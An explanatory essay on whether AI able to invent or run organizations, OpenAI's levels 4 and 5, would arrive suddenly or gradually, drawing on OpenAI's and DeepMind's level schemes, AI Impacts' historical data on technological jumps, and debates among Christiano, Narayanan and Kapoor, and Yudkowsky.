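# Would AI that innovates or runs organizations arrive in a jump or by degrees?

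## OpenAI's five levels and how a jump is measured

OpenAI sorts AI systems into five levels of ascending ability: chatbots, which hold conversations; reasoners, which solve problems; agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf; innovators, which would help people invent things or invent things themselves; and organizations, which would do the work of a whole company or institution. OpenAI uses the levels to track its progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

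Chatbots, reasoners and agents are already products. People disagree about how the other two levels, innovators and organizations, will arrive. Some expect them to follow from steady improvement of existing systems. Others think current systems lack some ability that will arrive all at once when somebody finds it. Ability could also improve steadily while its results come suddenly, or progress could speed up once AI does much of the research on AI. Testing any of these views requires a quantity to measure and a rule for what counts as a jump, and the list of levels includes neither.

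### The levels as Bloomberg reported them

According to PYMNTS, OpenAI presented the levels to its staff at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported them on 11 July. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, executives and other senior leaders drew up the list and considered it a work in progress. They planned to gather feedback from employees, investors and the board, and perhaps adjust the levels over time. They told staff that OpenAI was at level 1 and about to reach level 2. At the same meeting, they demonstrated a research project using GPT-4 that, in OpenAI's view, showed some new skills close to human reasoning.

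Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document with a short definition of each level, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* reprints.

| Level | Name | Definition in OpenAI's document, from Axios | Detail from Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | OpenAI's own position in July 2024 |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Basic problems, solved as well as by a person with a doctorate and no tools |
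| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Several days of action on a user's behalf |
| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | AI that can come up with new innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The most advanced level |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later described level 2 as emerging with o1, a model that reasons through a problem in steps before it answers. According to Maginative's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path to Level*, he said the move from level 1 to level 2 had taken a while, but level 2 would lead quickly to level 3. So Altman did not treat the levels as evenly spaced.

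### Two readings of level 4

The sources in the table describe level 4 differently. The OpenAI document and Goldman's (2024) *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* both say an innovator "can aid in invention". Bloomberg's own text refers to AI that comes up with innovations, The Decoder to AI that can make new inventions, and Maginative's account of Altman's talk to AI capable of new scientific discoveries.

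Aiding in invention is a very low bar, since even search engines and spreadsheets do it. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, had been around for years when OpenAI told its staff that the company was still on level 1. If helping inventors is enough, AI reached level 4 before level 2, and the levels are in the wrong order. Requiring a single general system to pass every lower level first would fix this, but the short definitions don't include that requirement.

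The stricter reading is much harder to meet, because the system has to make the discovery itself. Even then, a mathematician who picks a promising conjecture and gives it to a model to prove has done part of the work, perhaps the part that took the most judgement. Whether the model counts as an innovator depends on how much weight one gives to choosing the problem and checking the answer, so two people could agree on what AI has found and still disagree about whether level 4 has arrived.

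Level 5 has the same problem with size, since an organization can be a corner shop or a car manufacturer. Many firms run well without employing anyone with a doctorate or inventing anything. An AI system might therefore manage a small shop before it makes its first discovery, reaching level 5 before level 4. In this respect, the levels look more like different uses of AI than successive stages.

### Google DeepMind's alternative

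Researchers at Google DeepMind had published another five-step scheme in November 2023. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades a system on performance, or how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, or the range of tasks it does that well.

Morris and colleagues' lowest grade for AI, "emerging", covers systems equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one (originally "virtuoso") the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentiles refer only to people with the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with literate adults. They also class each system as narrow or general, and give a general system the grade it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 they judged ChatGPT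 competent at short essays and simple programming but only emerging at most other things, which made it an "emerging AGI". They rated AlphaFold as a superhuman narrow system.

AlphaFold fits clearly into one cell of DeepMind's grid, but on OpenAI's list it either belongs at level 4 or has no place, depending on how one interprets the levels.

Axios wrote that neither OpenAI's five levels nor DeepMind's refer to AI acting on its own initiative, but Morris and colleagues at DeepMind also grade autonomy. Their six-step autonomy scale runs from work done without AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. They keep it separate from the capability levels because a more capable system can be given more autonomy but doesn't have to be.

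DeepMind's scheme comes closer to measurement than OpenAI's, but nobody can yet use it to plot progress over time. Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark, and they leave open which tasks should count towards generality and what share of them a system must master. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that classing systems as either narrow or general is too coarse, and proposed five degrees of generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits DeepMind's scheme with making generality and autonomy explicit, but finds that the link between human percentiles and levels needs more detail and that there is no fixed procedure for revisions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on DeepMind's levels, points to a lack of empirical grounding, and offers a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities as a basis for better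 tests.

Morris and colleagues also warn that progress between levels may be nonlinear. They suggest, in passing and without data, that a system that could learn new skills might reach the next level sooner.

### Do levels 4 and 5 go beyond human level?

Bloomberg's headline described the scale as a ranking of progress towards human-level problem solving, but there is a decent case that its top two levels are above human level. No individual can do the work of a large organization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general domains, and he includes systems that do this by combining many lesser intelligences. A few thousand cooperating AI agents that together replace a corporation would fit his definition fairly well. An AI that regularly produced inventions beyond the reach of human inventors might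 fit it too. In an earlier post, *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI pictured systems that exceed experts in most domains and carry out as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations.

OpenAI could reply that it means a system that does what a human organization does, but no better. The Decoder takes level 5 to correspond to AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, and Morris and colleagues place the charter's threshold at "exceptional", one grade below superintelligence. Similarly, a system that invents as fast and as well as human inventors is still within the human range.

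The disagreement is over whether the amount of work counts or only its quality. This matters in practice because, if level 5 lies above anything one person can do, a scale of human percentiles ends before reaching it. "Superhuman" means that a system beats everyone, but doesn't indicate by how much.

### A list has no trend

OpenAI's levels are in order, but the distance between them isn't defined. The difference between "agents" (level 3) and "innovators" (level 4) is 1 only because of how the list is numbered. A graph of level numbers against the dates they were reached will always look like a staircase, even when the underlying ability rises smoothly, just as a child who grows gradually still passes one metre in height on a single day.

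Distinguishing a jump from gradual progress requires a metric with a value at each date. Discussions of AI mostly use two metrics. A model's time horizon, used by the testing organization METR, is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the working time a skilled human needs. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score.

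Whether progress looks like a jump can depend on the metric. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collected cases of sudden technological progress in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) to learn how often they occur. It found that nuclear weapons brought a jump in energy released per weight of explosive equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but were not clearly any progress in explosive energy per dollar. Neither the time horizon nor the ECI directly measures invention or the running of a business, so a smooth curve on either is evidence about levels 4 and 5 only to the extent that those abilities rise with it.

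### The size of a jump

AI Impacts measures a jump in years: how much earlier did the progress come than the old trend would have delivered it? AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure. Take the last known value and the past rate of progress, work out what value to expect by now, and compare it with the value observed. For a trend that gains a constant amount every year,

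jump in years = (observed value − expected value) ÷ past yearly rate.

In AI Impacts' example, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. At that rate it would be 610 today, but it is 800. The difference of 190 units equals 95 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts also gets 95 by taking the 100 years that 200 units of progress would have required and subtracting the 5 years that passed.

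Many technologies grow by a constant percentage instead, and for them the calculation needs logarithms:

jump in years = log(observed value ÷ expected value) ÷ log(yearly growth factor).

The growth factor is 1.05 for a quantity that grows 5% a year and 2 for one that doubles every year. If the quantity at 600 had been growing by a third of one percent a year, which is also about 2 units, the expected value would still be about 610. But the jump to 800 would now come to about 81 years, because the yearly gains on an exponential curve increase, so it would have reached 800 sooner than a straight line would.

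On a logarithmic scale, a large growth factor can amount to a jump of only a few years. For example, a quantity that usually doubles every year might grow sixteenfold in the year after the last reading. One doubling was expected, and the remaining factor of 8 is three more doublings, so this is a three-year jump.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It calls a jump robust if the new point also departs clearly from a well-established trend, which is a matter of judgement. These thresholds suit ships and bridges better than AI. For a quantity that doubles every six months, a ten-year jump means twenty extra doublings, or a value about a million times higher than expected, which hardly anything could reach. A two-year jump would make the value sixteen times higher than expected, and most people would call that a break with the trend. A report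 that AI has shown no jumps should therefore state the threshold it used.

AI Impacts' method needs at least two earlier points to establish a rate of progress, so the first score on a new benchmark cannot count as a jump, however startling. The method also subtracts the time that has passed, so if a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress in a day, AI Impacts counts no jump. Goldman suggested in 2024 that OpenAI might keep its progress quiet and then announce a "Eureka!" moment that skipped a level or two. Such an announcement would astonish the public, but it would not count as a jump if it revealed only what the old trend would have produced over the years OpenAI kept quiet.

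### Changes of pace and fast growth

A jump lifts a trend to a new level, whereas a change of pace lastingly alters its slope. If the yearly gain of the quantity that stood at 600 units rises from 2 units to 10, a year later it stands at 610 against an expected 602, which puts it 4 years ahead. Each later yearly reading will be at most about 4 years ahead of the forecast from the previous reading, well short of the ten-year mark. But if nobody takes a reading for five years, the next one is 650 against an expected 610, and the formula gives a 20-year jump even though the quantity grew by a steady 10 units a year.

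Telling the two apart thus takes frequent measurement and some patience. AI Impacts generally waits for two surprises in a row before it treats a faster rate as the new trend. Sometimes a single invention brings both a jump and a faster rate. In 1987 a new ceramic material raised the record temperature for superconductivity by 140 years' worth of progress, and around the same point the record's yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin.

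Growth can also become very fast without a jump or a sudden change of slope. On a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate rises as the quantity rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. World economic output over the last ten thousand years roughly follows such a curve. A single formula covers the periods before and after the industrial revolution, even though the revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia. Someone can therefore expect AI to transform the economy within a few years and consistently deny that there will be a jump.

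The choice of curve therefore matters, and there is no neutral way to make it. AI Impacts normally assumes a straight line or an exponential, and leans towards the exponential when the data are ambiguous. On that assumption the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size, but on a hyperbolic curve it was 11 or 13 years ahead.

### Capability, results and adoption

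Progress in a technology can be measured in many ways. For the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, AI Impacts lists measures that include how much cotton a gin can clean per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, how much users actually clean per day, and how many gins are in use. A new design might double the laboratory figure in an afternoon, while farmers might take decades to buy it.

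An AI system's capability is what it can do under test. Its results are what comes of using it, such as discoveries or profits, and its adoption is how widely people use it. These can change at different speeds. A small gain in reliability may turn an assistant that nobody trusts into one that completes its tasks, so results jump even though capability has risen only slightly. When laws or habits keep a capable system out of use, capability can jump while results rise slowly.

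Morris and colleagues want to grade a system's potential and leave deployment out of the definition, since deployment involves non-technical obstacles, both legal and social. They admit that a system's potential and its performance in practice can differ a lot. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "expert" for the pictures it could produce, but thought it might be only "competent" in practice, because most users could not write prompts good enough to get those results.

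Level 5 describes an AI that can do the work of an organization, but it is hard to see how anyone would establish that capability without letting an AI run an organization. The result of such a trial would depend on the model, its customers, its suppliers and the law, and a failure might come from any of them.

### Thresholds and safeguards

Some proposals for governing AI work best if the next levels arrive by degrees. On 30 November 2026, in the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies show that they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. The post also calls for adjustable limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. If ability rises by degrees, developers who test every new model can see a threshold coming and prepare for it. After a large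 jump, one model could pass several thresholds between two rounds of testing, and the safeguards for the highest of them might not exist yet. A change of pace would be less abrupt but would still leave less time to prepare.

The proposal also depends on the metric. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This gap is serious because better reasoning is one of the more likely routes to an AI that makes discoveries, and a model could get much better at research while its perplexity barely changed. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much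 smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should lie or who would check that companies keep to it.

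## The case that the later levels arrive by degrees

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, made the best-known case for gradual arrival in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He later bet on gradual arrival against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects sudden change. "Takeoff" usually means the period when AI goes from one useful technology among many to driving the whole economy. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

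The "slow" change Christiano expects would still be faster than any in history. A doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy now grows by about 3%. He denies only that the economy will go straight from ordinary growth to doubling in one year. He also expects AI to matter sooner than believers in a jump do, because he thinks the systems that precede the most powerful ones will already have large effects.

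### Weaker versions come first

His main argument is that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at some valuable job, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse at it. The slightly worse system is still worth a lot, so people use it, and by the time the better one arrives the world has already absorbed most of the change. The slightly worse system also had a slightly worse predecessor, and so on back to the chatbots.

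We would therefore expect AI to suggest battery improvements for a chemist to sift through before it could invent a better battery unaided. Perhaps one in fifty suggestions would be worth testing at first, and later one in five. Similarly, an AI running a shop would need a manager to step in every hour, then every day, then every month, before it could run the shop alone for a year. If progress goes this way, nobody will be able to name the date on which AI became an innovator or an organization.

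The argument depends on the weaker version existing and on people using it, and neither is certain. Some ability behind invention might be all-or-nothing, just as a lump of uranium slightly below the critical mass doesn't explode at all. And if firms take five years to adopt a tool while laboratories release a better one every few months, hardly anyone will have used the weaker versions when the strong one arrives. The economy would then get a shock even though ability had risen by degrees.

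Around the same time, Katja Grace of AI Impacts began collecting reasons to expect a jump around the arrival of AGI, in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), and did not find any of them very compelling. But many people who had thought about the question still gave a sudden, local takeoff a substantial probability, so she concluded that she was probably missing something.

### Competition and small inputs

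Christiano's argument would be weak if each version were enormously better than the last. Competition is one reason to expect small steps. When improving a metric is worth money, many people try to improve it, and they take the big, easy improvements first. A method that made AI ten times better at invention for the same cost would be extremely valuable, so if one laboratory overlooked it, a rival would soon find it. Large unclaimed gains should therefore be rare on metrics that people care about, and more common on metrics that nobody has tried hard to improve.

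This works better for some abilities than for others. Customers pay for better coding every month, so laboratories have a strong reason to pursue small gains in it. Inventions are rare and can take years to prove their worth, so a laboratory might take much longer to notice even a large gain in a model's ability to produce them.

Another reason is that progress in AI is the sum of many separate improvements in chips, data, training methods and the software around a model. Suppose one of these improvements normally contributes 2% of a year's progress, and one year it contributes ten times as much. The year's total rises by 18%, which puts the field about two months ahead of the trend. To put the field two years ahead, the same improvement would have to contribute about a hundred times its usual amount.

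The arithmetic assumes that the inputs add up. It fails where one missing part holds back all the others, as a car without a clutch can't move however good its engine is. It also fails if somebody suddenly spends far more on all the inputs at once. The historical evidence for it is thin, too. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, thought it made intuitive sense that a trend which depends on many parts would be smoother. But the eight trends in her data closest to basic physics weren't especially jumpy, although one might expect such trends to have few parts and many jumps.

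### From helping to inventing

New systems usually help people with a job before they do it alone. A model might first find relevant papers for a mathematician, then check a proof, then supply a step in one, then write whole proofs of statements the mathematician picks, and finally pick the statements itself. The looser reading of level 4 covers the early part of this sequence, and the stricter reading covers the end. On the gradual view, AI moves from one to the other without a jump because its share of the work keeps growing.

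A steady shift in who does the work can still produce a steep rise in speed. If people do 10% of the work and the AI's part takes almost no time, a project goes ten times as fast. At 5% it goes twenty times as fast, and at 1% a hundred times. Defenders of the gradual view can answer that the speedup would reach ten and twenty times before it reached a hundred, so anyone watching would get a warning. How long the warning lasts depends on how quickly the last few percent of human work disappear, and the argument includes no reason to think they will disappear slowly.

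### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, defend another kind of gradual view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, choosing to use those products, and slowly reorganizing work around them. They argue that only the first can move at the speed of AI research. They usually compare this process to the adoption of electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, and the large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned the buildings and retrained the workers.

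Narayanan and Kapoor also point to the gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably, which matters most where mistakes have serious consequences. A hospital won't let a model diagnose patients just because it did well on an exam. So they expect the economic effects of AI to take decades. A sudden gain in ability wouldn't by itself refute that forecast, because the hospital would still have to run its trials.

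"Gradual" therefore covers two very different forecasts. Christiano thinks the world economy may double in four years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of adjustment. Narayanan and Kapoor also give reason to doubt a premise Christiano needs, that people will put weaker versions to use before stronger ones arrive.

The argument for gradual arrival is fairly strong for AI-run organizations. A company has to sign contracts, hold property and answer to courts, and legislatures will take a while to let software do any of this by itself. The argument is weaker for invention, because an AI can prove a theorem without anyone's permission, though a drug it designs still has to go through clinical trials.

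The 69-year gap between two forecasts by AI researchers is probably better evidence that people answer such questions inconsistently than that adoption will take 69 years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, that the median estimate in a large survey was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. They explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. That explanation is doubtful, because respondents were told to think about feasibility and ignore adoption in both questions. Sarma and colleagues also mention that different wordings of the same question can move the answers by ten to 15 years.

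In a guide to the essay published later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also wrote a joint article with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI taking over AI research and pulling far ahead of people within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, and that strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be one.

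This is a large concession when applied to OpenAI's levels, because a level 5 AI, which could do the work of any organization, would probably count as strong AGI. The normal-technology view therefore mostly describes the years before level 5 and leaves open how level 5 will arrive.

### Thirty-eight trends

None of these arguments establishes that technologies advance smoothly. To find out, AI Impacts ran 21 case studies covering 38 trends, chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years' worth of progress, and 15 had at least one of more than a century's worth. AI Impacts counted 88 jumps, from 63 separate events.

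Many of the 88 jumps came from trends so short or noisy that a point far from the curve was not very surprising. Only 14 were both robust and equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. These occurred in 12 of the trends, and ten events account for all of them.

| Event | Metric | Jump in years | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 | First of five record-breaking pyramids in about a century |
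| *Great Eastern* steamship | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition; its holds were never full |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Electric signals replaced ships; the cable lasted about a month |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Came after years with little financial support |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft at last had the range to cross |
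| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 | New theory of bridge design; very busy crossing |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 | Gave up accuracy and payload for distance |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics and enormous spending |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets at last had the range to cross |
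| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | New class of material |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump. Chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength by weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Grace suggests several causes. Fission released a kind of energy that no earlier explosive had used, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass. A bomb was also already worth a huge effort by the time physicists understood that it was possible, and the Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 money.

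The telegraph was just as abrupt, but only for short messages. Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that rate, a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. When AI Impacts measured telecommunications by how much information a line could carry and how far, it found no ten-year jump between 1840 and 2015.

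The two AI trends in the study were much smoother. The best chess program's rating made no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. Grace calls the trend so smooth that a point four years ahead of it in 2008 is "eye-catching". AlexNet, the neural network whose win in a 2012 image-labelling contest persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in error rates.

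These two results support the gradual view less than they seem to. The AlexNet trend consisted of only two years of contest results, which are too few to establish a trend. The ten-year threshold is too high for a field that moves as fast as AI. The chess record does support a narrower claim, that a program can go from mediocre to far better than any person without a sudden jump in its rating.

### Do people leave large gains unclaimed?

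The ten events also allow a rough test of the competition argument, and two of them fit it well. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, and apparently nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The Paris Gun could shell a city from 75 miles away but wasn't accurate enough to hit a smaller target. Nobody had reached these sizes and heights before because they weren't worth reaching, so rivals hadn't missed a valuable gain.

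The transatlantic telegraph doesn't fit this pattern. A fast link between London and New York was plainly valuable, yet when the first cable failed, it wasn't replaced for eight years, mostly for lack of support. One businessman, Cyrus Field, seems to have led all five attempts and put in much of his own money. If he had been less stubborn, the link might have taken even longer. Today's AI laboratories have more money and more rivals than Field had, so such a delay is less likely, but it could still happen to an idea that most researchers think is hopeless.

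The wider figures give some support to the competition argument. Sixteen of the 38 trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and they had 73 jumps, 32 of them longer than a century. Six trends tracked something close to the purpose of a product, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and they had only two jumps, neither longer than a century. But six trends is a very small sample, and the count apparently leaves out two early cotton gins that looked like jumps of over a thousand years, which AI Impacts attributed to possible gaps in its knowledge. Grace says nobody has yet answered the underlying question of whether jumps are rarer where people try harder to raise the metric.

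If the pattern holds, scores on particular benchmarks should jump more often than the overall usefulness of AI. Running a business is close to what the product is for, so an AI's ability to do it should rise fairly smoothly.

### What the study can show about AI

AI Impacts looked for jumps where it already suspected them, so its figures overstate how common jumps are. About 32% of its trends had a robust jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and it treats this share as a rough upper limit for technology in general. However, its method leaves out metrics that start from zero, which could lead it to undercount jumps.

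As with the *Great Eastern*, whether a trend shows a jump can depend on the curve fitted to it. The land speed record had no ten-year jumps when measured against a single straight line, but four when measured against several. All ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had jumps, compared with about half of the 20 that kept one shape throughout. Some of the jumps therefore probably appear only because a simple curve fitted the data badly.

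Robust jumps of more than a century look much rarer when counted per year than when measured as a share of progress. The average trend had about one every thousand years, but these jumps made up about 14% of all its progress. For example, the Pyramid of Djoser raised the record height for a structure from about 13 metres to 62.5. It was one event in thousands of years, but it was the first structure to reach 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 metres.

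For OpenAI's levels, 14% is the more relevant figure, because the question is how AI will pass a given level, not how many years pass without a large jump first. If level 4 lies at an arbitrary point on a typical trend, the chance that a large jump carries AI past it is about 14%, or less after allowing for how AI Impacts chose its trends. That favours gradual arrival, but not by enough to dismiss a jump. Grace concluded in 2020 that large jumps were more common than she had thought.

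These odds look less comforting given that 15 of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at least once, and that in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace presents this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a jump in AI would probably start a faster trend, and the years after the jump would be more eventful than the jump itself.

### Sempere's estimate

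The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He judged, mostly from their Wikipedia entries, that 19 had gone through a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the list.

Sempere guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests for a large and robust jump. That would be four of the 50 technologies, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%. The figure is well below AI Impacts' 32%, as one would expect from a list that was not selected for suspected jumps. But the two figures are only loosely comparable, because AI Impacts counted trends, and a technology such as aviation has dozens of them. Sempere also relied on his own judgement where AI Impacts used data, and he suspected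 that his interest in jumps made him see too many.

For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large, robust jump to about 30%, with a yearly chance of perhaps 2% if AI is the kind of technology that has them. Together these imply about a 3% chance in any given five years. He admitted that he hadn't derived the numbers in a principled way, and that they might hold only while people do the research. They also cover jumps at any point in AI's development, including those so long before or after level 4 that they would have no bearing on how AI reaches it.

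Sempere's 3% and AI Impacts' 14% are compatible. Sempere's figures give the chance of a jump in a short period, and progress in most short periods is modest. If AI passes level 4 in the next five years, progress in those years will have been unusually fast, so the chance that it included a jump is higher than 3%.

### Brockman's change of mind

At a press briefing on 3 September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, the company's Greg Brockman told journalists that AGI had come in bits and pieces, rather than in the one big moment he had originally predicted (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*).

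Brockman still singled out one model. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that he called Astra a "generational leap", said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, and thought that its arrival "might be about this model". He closed the briefing by welcoming the journalists to the AGI era, as Franzen (2026) also reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Ability could have risen by degrees and Astra could still be the first model past some line, but where to draw that line is a matter of taste, and Brockman was launching a product when he made these remarks.

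His remark is still some evidence, because he had predicted the opposite and had no obvious reason to admit it. He is also a poor judge of how the change looks from outside. People who work at a laboratory see every intermediate model and failed attempt, so progress seems smoother to them than to a customer who sees a new model twice a year. Some of Astra's improvement may also come from spending. Forlini quotes OpenAI describing the training run as its largest "by far", and a much larger run can put a model ahead of the trend without any new idea.

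Adoption seems slow, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The feature Brockman linked most closely to the AGI era was Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person does. Anthropic, a rival laboratory, released a test version of the same ability in 2024, but Forlini observed two years later that it was still not a mainstream part of most people's work on a computer.

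## The case that a missing ability would arrive all at once

If AI innovators and AI-run organizations depend on an ability that no current system has, progress so far is weak evidence about how they will arrive. Benchmark scores could rise smoothly for years without bringing either closer. Someone could then find the missing ability, and both might follow within months.

*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) distinguishes the sudden emergence of AGI from an "explosive aftermath", in which AGI's capabilities change very fast once it exists. AGI could emerge gradually and still have an explosive aftermath, though people often discuss the two together. A missing ability is relevant to whether AGI emerges suddenly, whereas the research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that improves it, mainly concerns the aftermath.

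### A new method need not be sudden

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, both think that language models will never become AGI. According to Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. If either is right, AGI needs a new method. But a new method can start out mediocre and improve slowly, so neither view implies a jump.

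The transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, dates from 2017, and its first commercial success, ChatGPT, came five years later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the possibility of a jump seriously. But in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that researchers can plot graphs on which the transformer was only a modest improvement on its rivals.

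Alexander expects AI laboratories to keep enlarging language models for as long as this brings better results. When it stops, they will try the alternatives that researchers have already proposed, and whichever one works will probably continue from the same point at the same rate. He also estimates how long a new method might take, using a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. If T years have passed since the last breakthrough of a given size, then

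chance of waiting more than t further years = T ÷ (T + t).

Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the chance that something equally important arrives within the next three years is 3 ÷ (9 + 3), or 25%. This figure is very rough, because the rule uses only the date of the last breakthrough. It also doesn't cover how far above the old trend a new method would start. A method that learned far more from the same computing power could start well above it, because laboratories would run it in data centres they had built for language models.

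### From apes to people

People have been to the Moon and chimpanzees haven't even built a cart, though the biological difference between them is small. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both brains have the same main parts and that people have no special module for engineering. The most obvious difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger, and it grew to that size in small steps. They conclude that a modest improvement to a mind can enormously increase what it can do, and that this can probably happen with AI too.

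Paul Christiano replies that chimpanzees are nearly useless because natural selection never selected for usefulness, an argument he and Yudkowsky debated at length (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, and technology was a by-product. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should find the useful but slightly worse versions that natural selection skipped. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* adds that natural selection did favour the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, and that it is unclear whether people are unusually far ahead of earlier hominids in that ability.

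Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of people but not 10% of their impact. Natural selection prepared people to chip flint and outwit each other, yet the same brain turned out to be general enough for the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed to build a nuclear power station. Since natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, some small change must greatly widen what a mind can learn.

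This is a good reason to believe that such a change exists, but a weaker reason to expect a jump. AI developers could find the change early, while the rest of their system is still poor. It would then bring only a modest gain, and later improvements would build on it gradually. Yudkowsky's case for a jump holds only if developers find the change late, after everything else is in place.

#### How much of the human lead is culture?

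A person who grew up alone in a forest wouldn't get to the Moon any more than a chimpanzee would. There are far more people than chimpanzees, and people can talk, write and teach. According to *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, chimpanzees have fairly good memory and social skills but seriously lack cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Parrots can form words, but they don't have even a simple language of their own.

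If culture explains most of the human lead over apes, that lead is much weaker evidence for a jump in AI. The great change for our ancestors was that knowledge began to accumulate, and language models start with a large part of that knowledge. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may not be thresholds for AI.

Yudkowsky had already considered the cultural explanation in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He accepted that the more one credits numbers and writing, the less one can credit better brains. But he argued that chimpanzees that could pass all their knowledge to each other would probably still never understand linear algebra, so culture isn't enough without intelligence. He also thought people might be only just past the threshold for sharing knowledge. AI systems could copy whole skills to each other, while people slowly pass on a small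 part of what they know by talking and writing.

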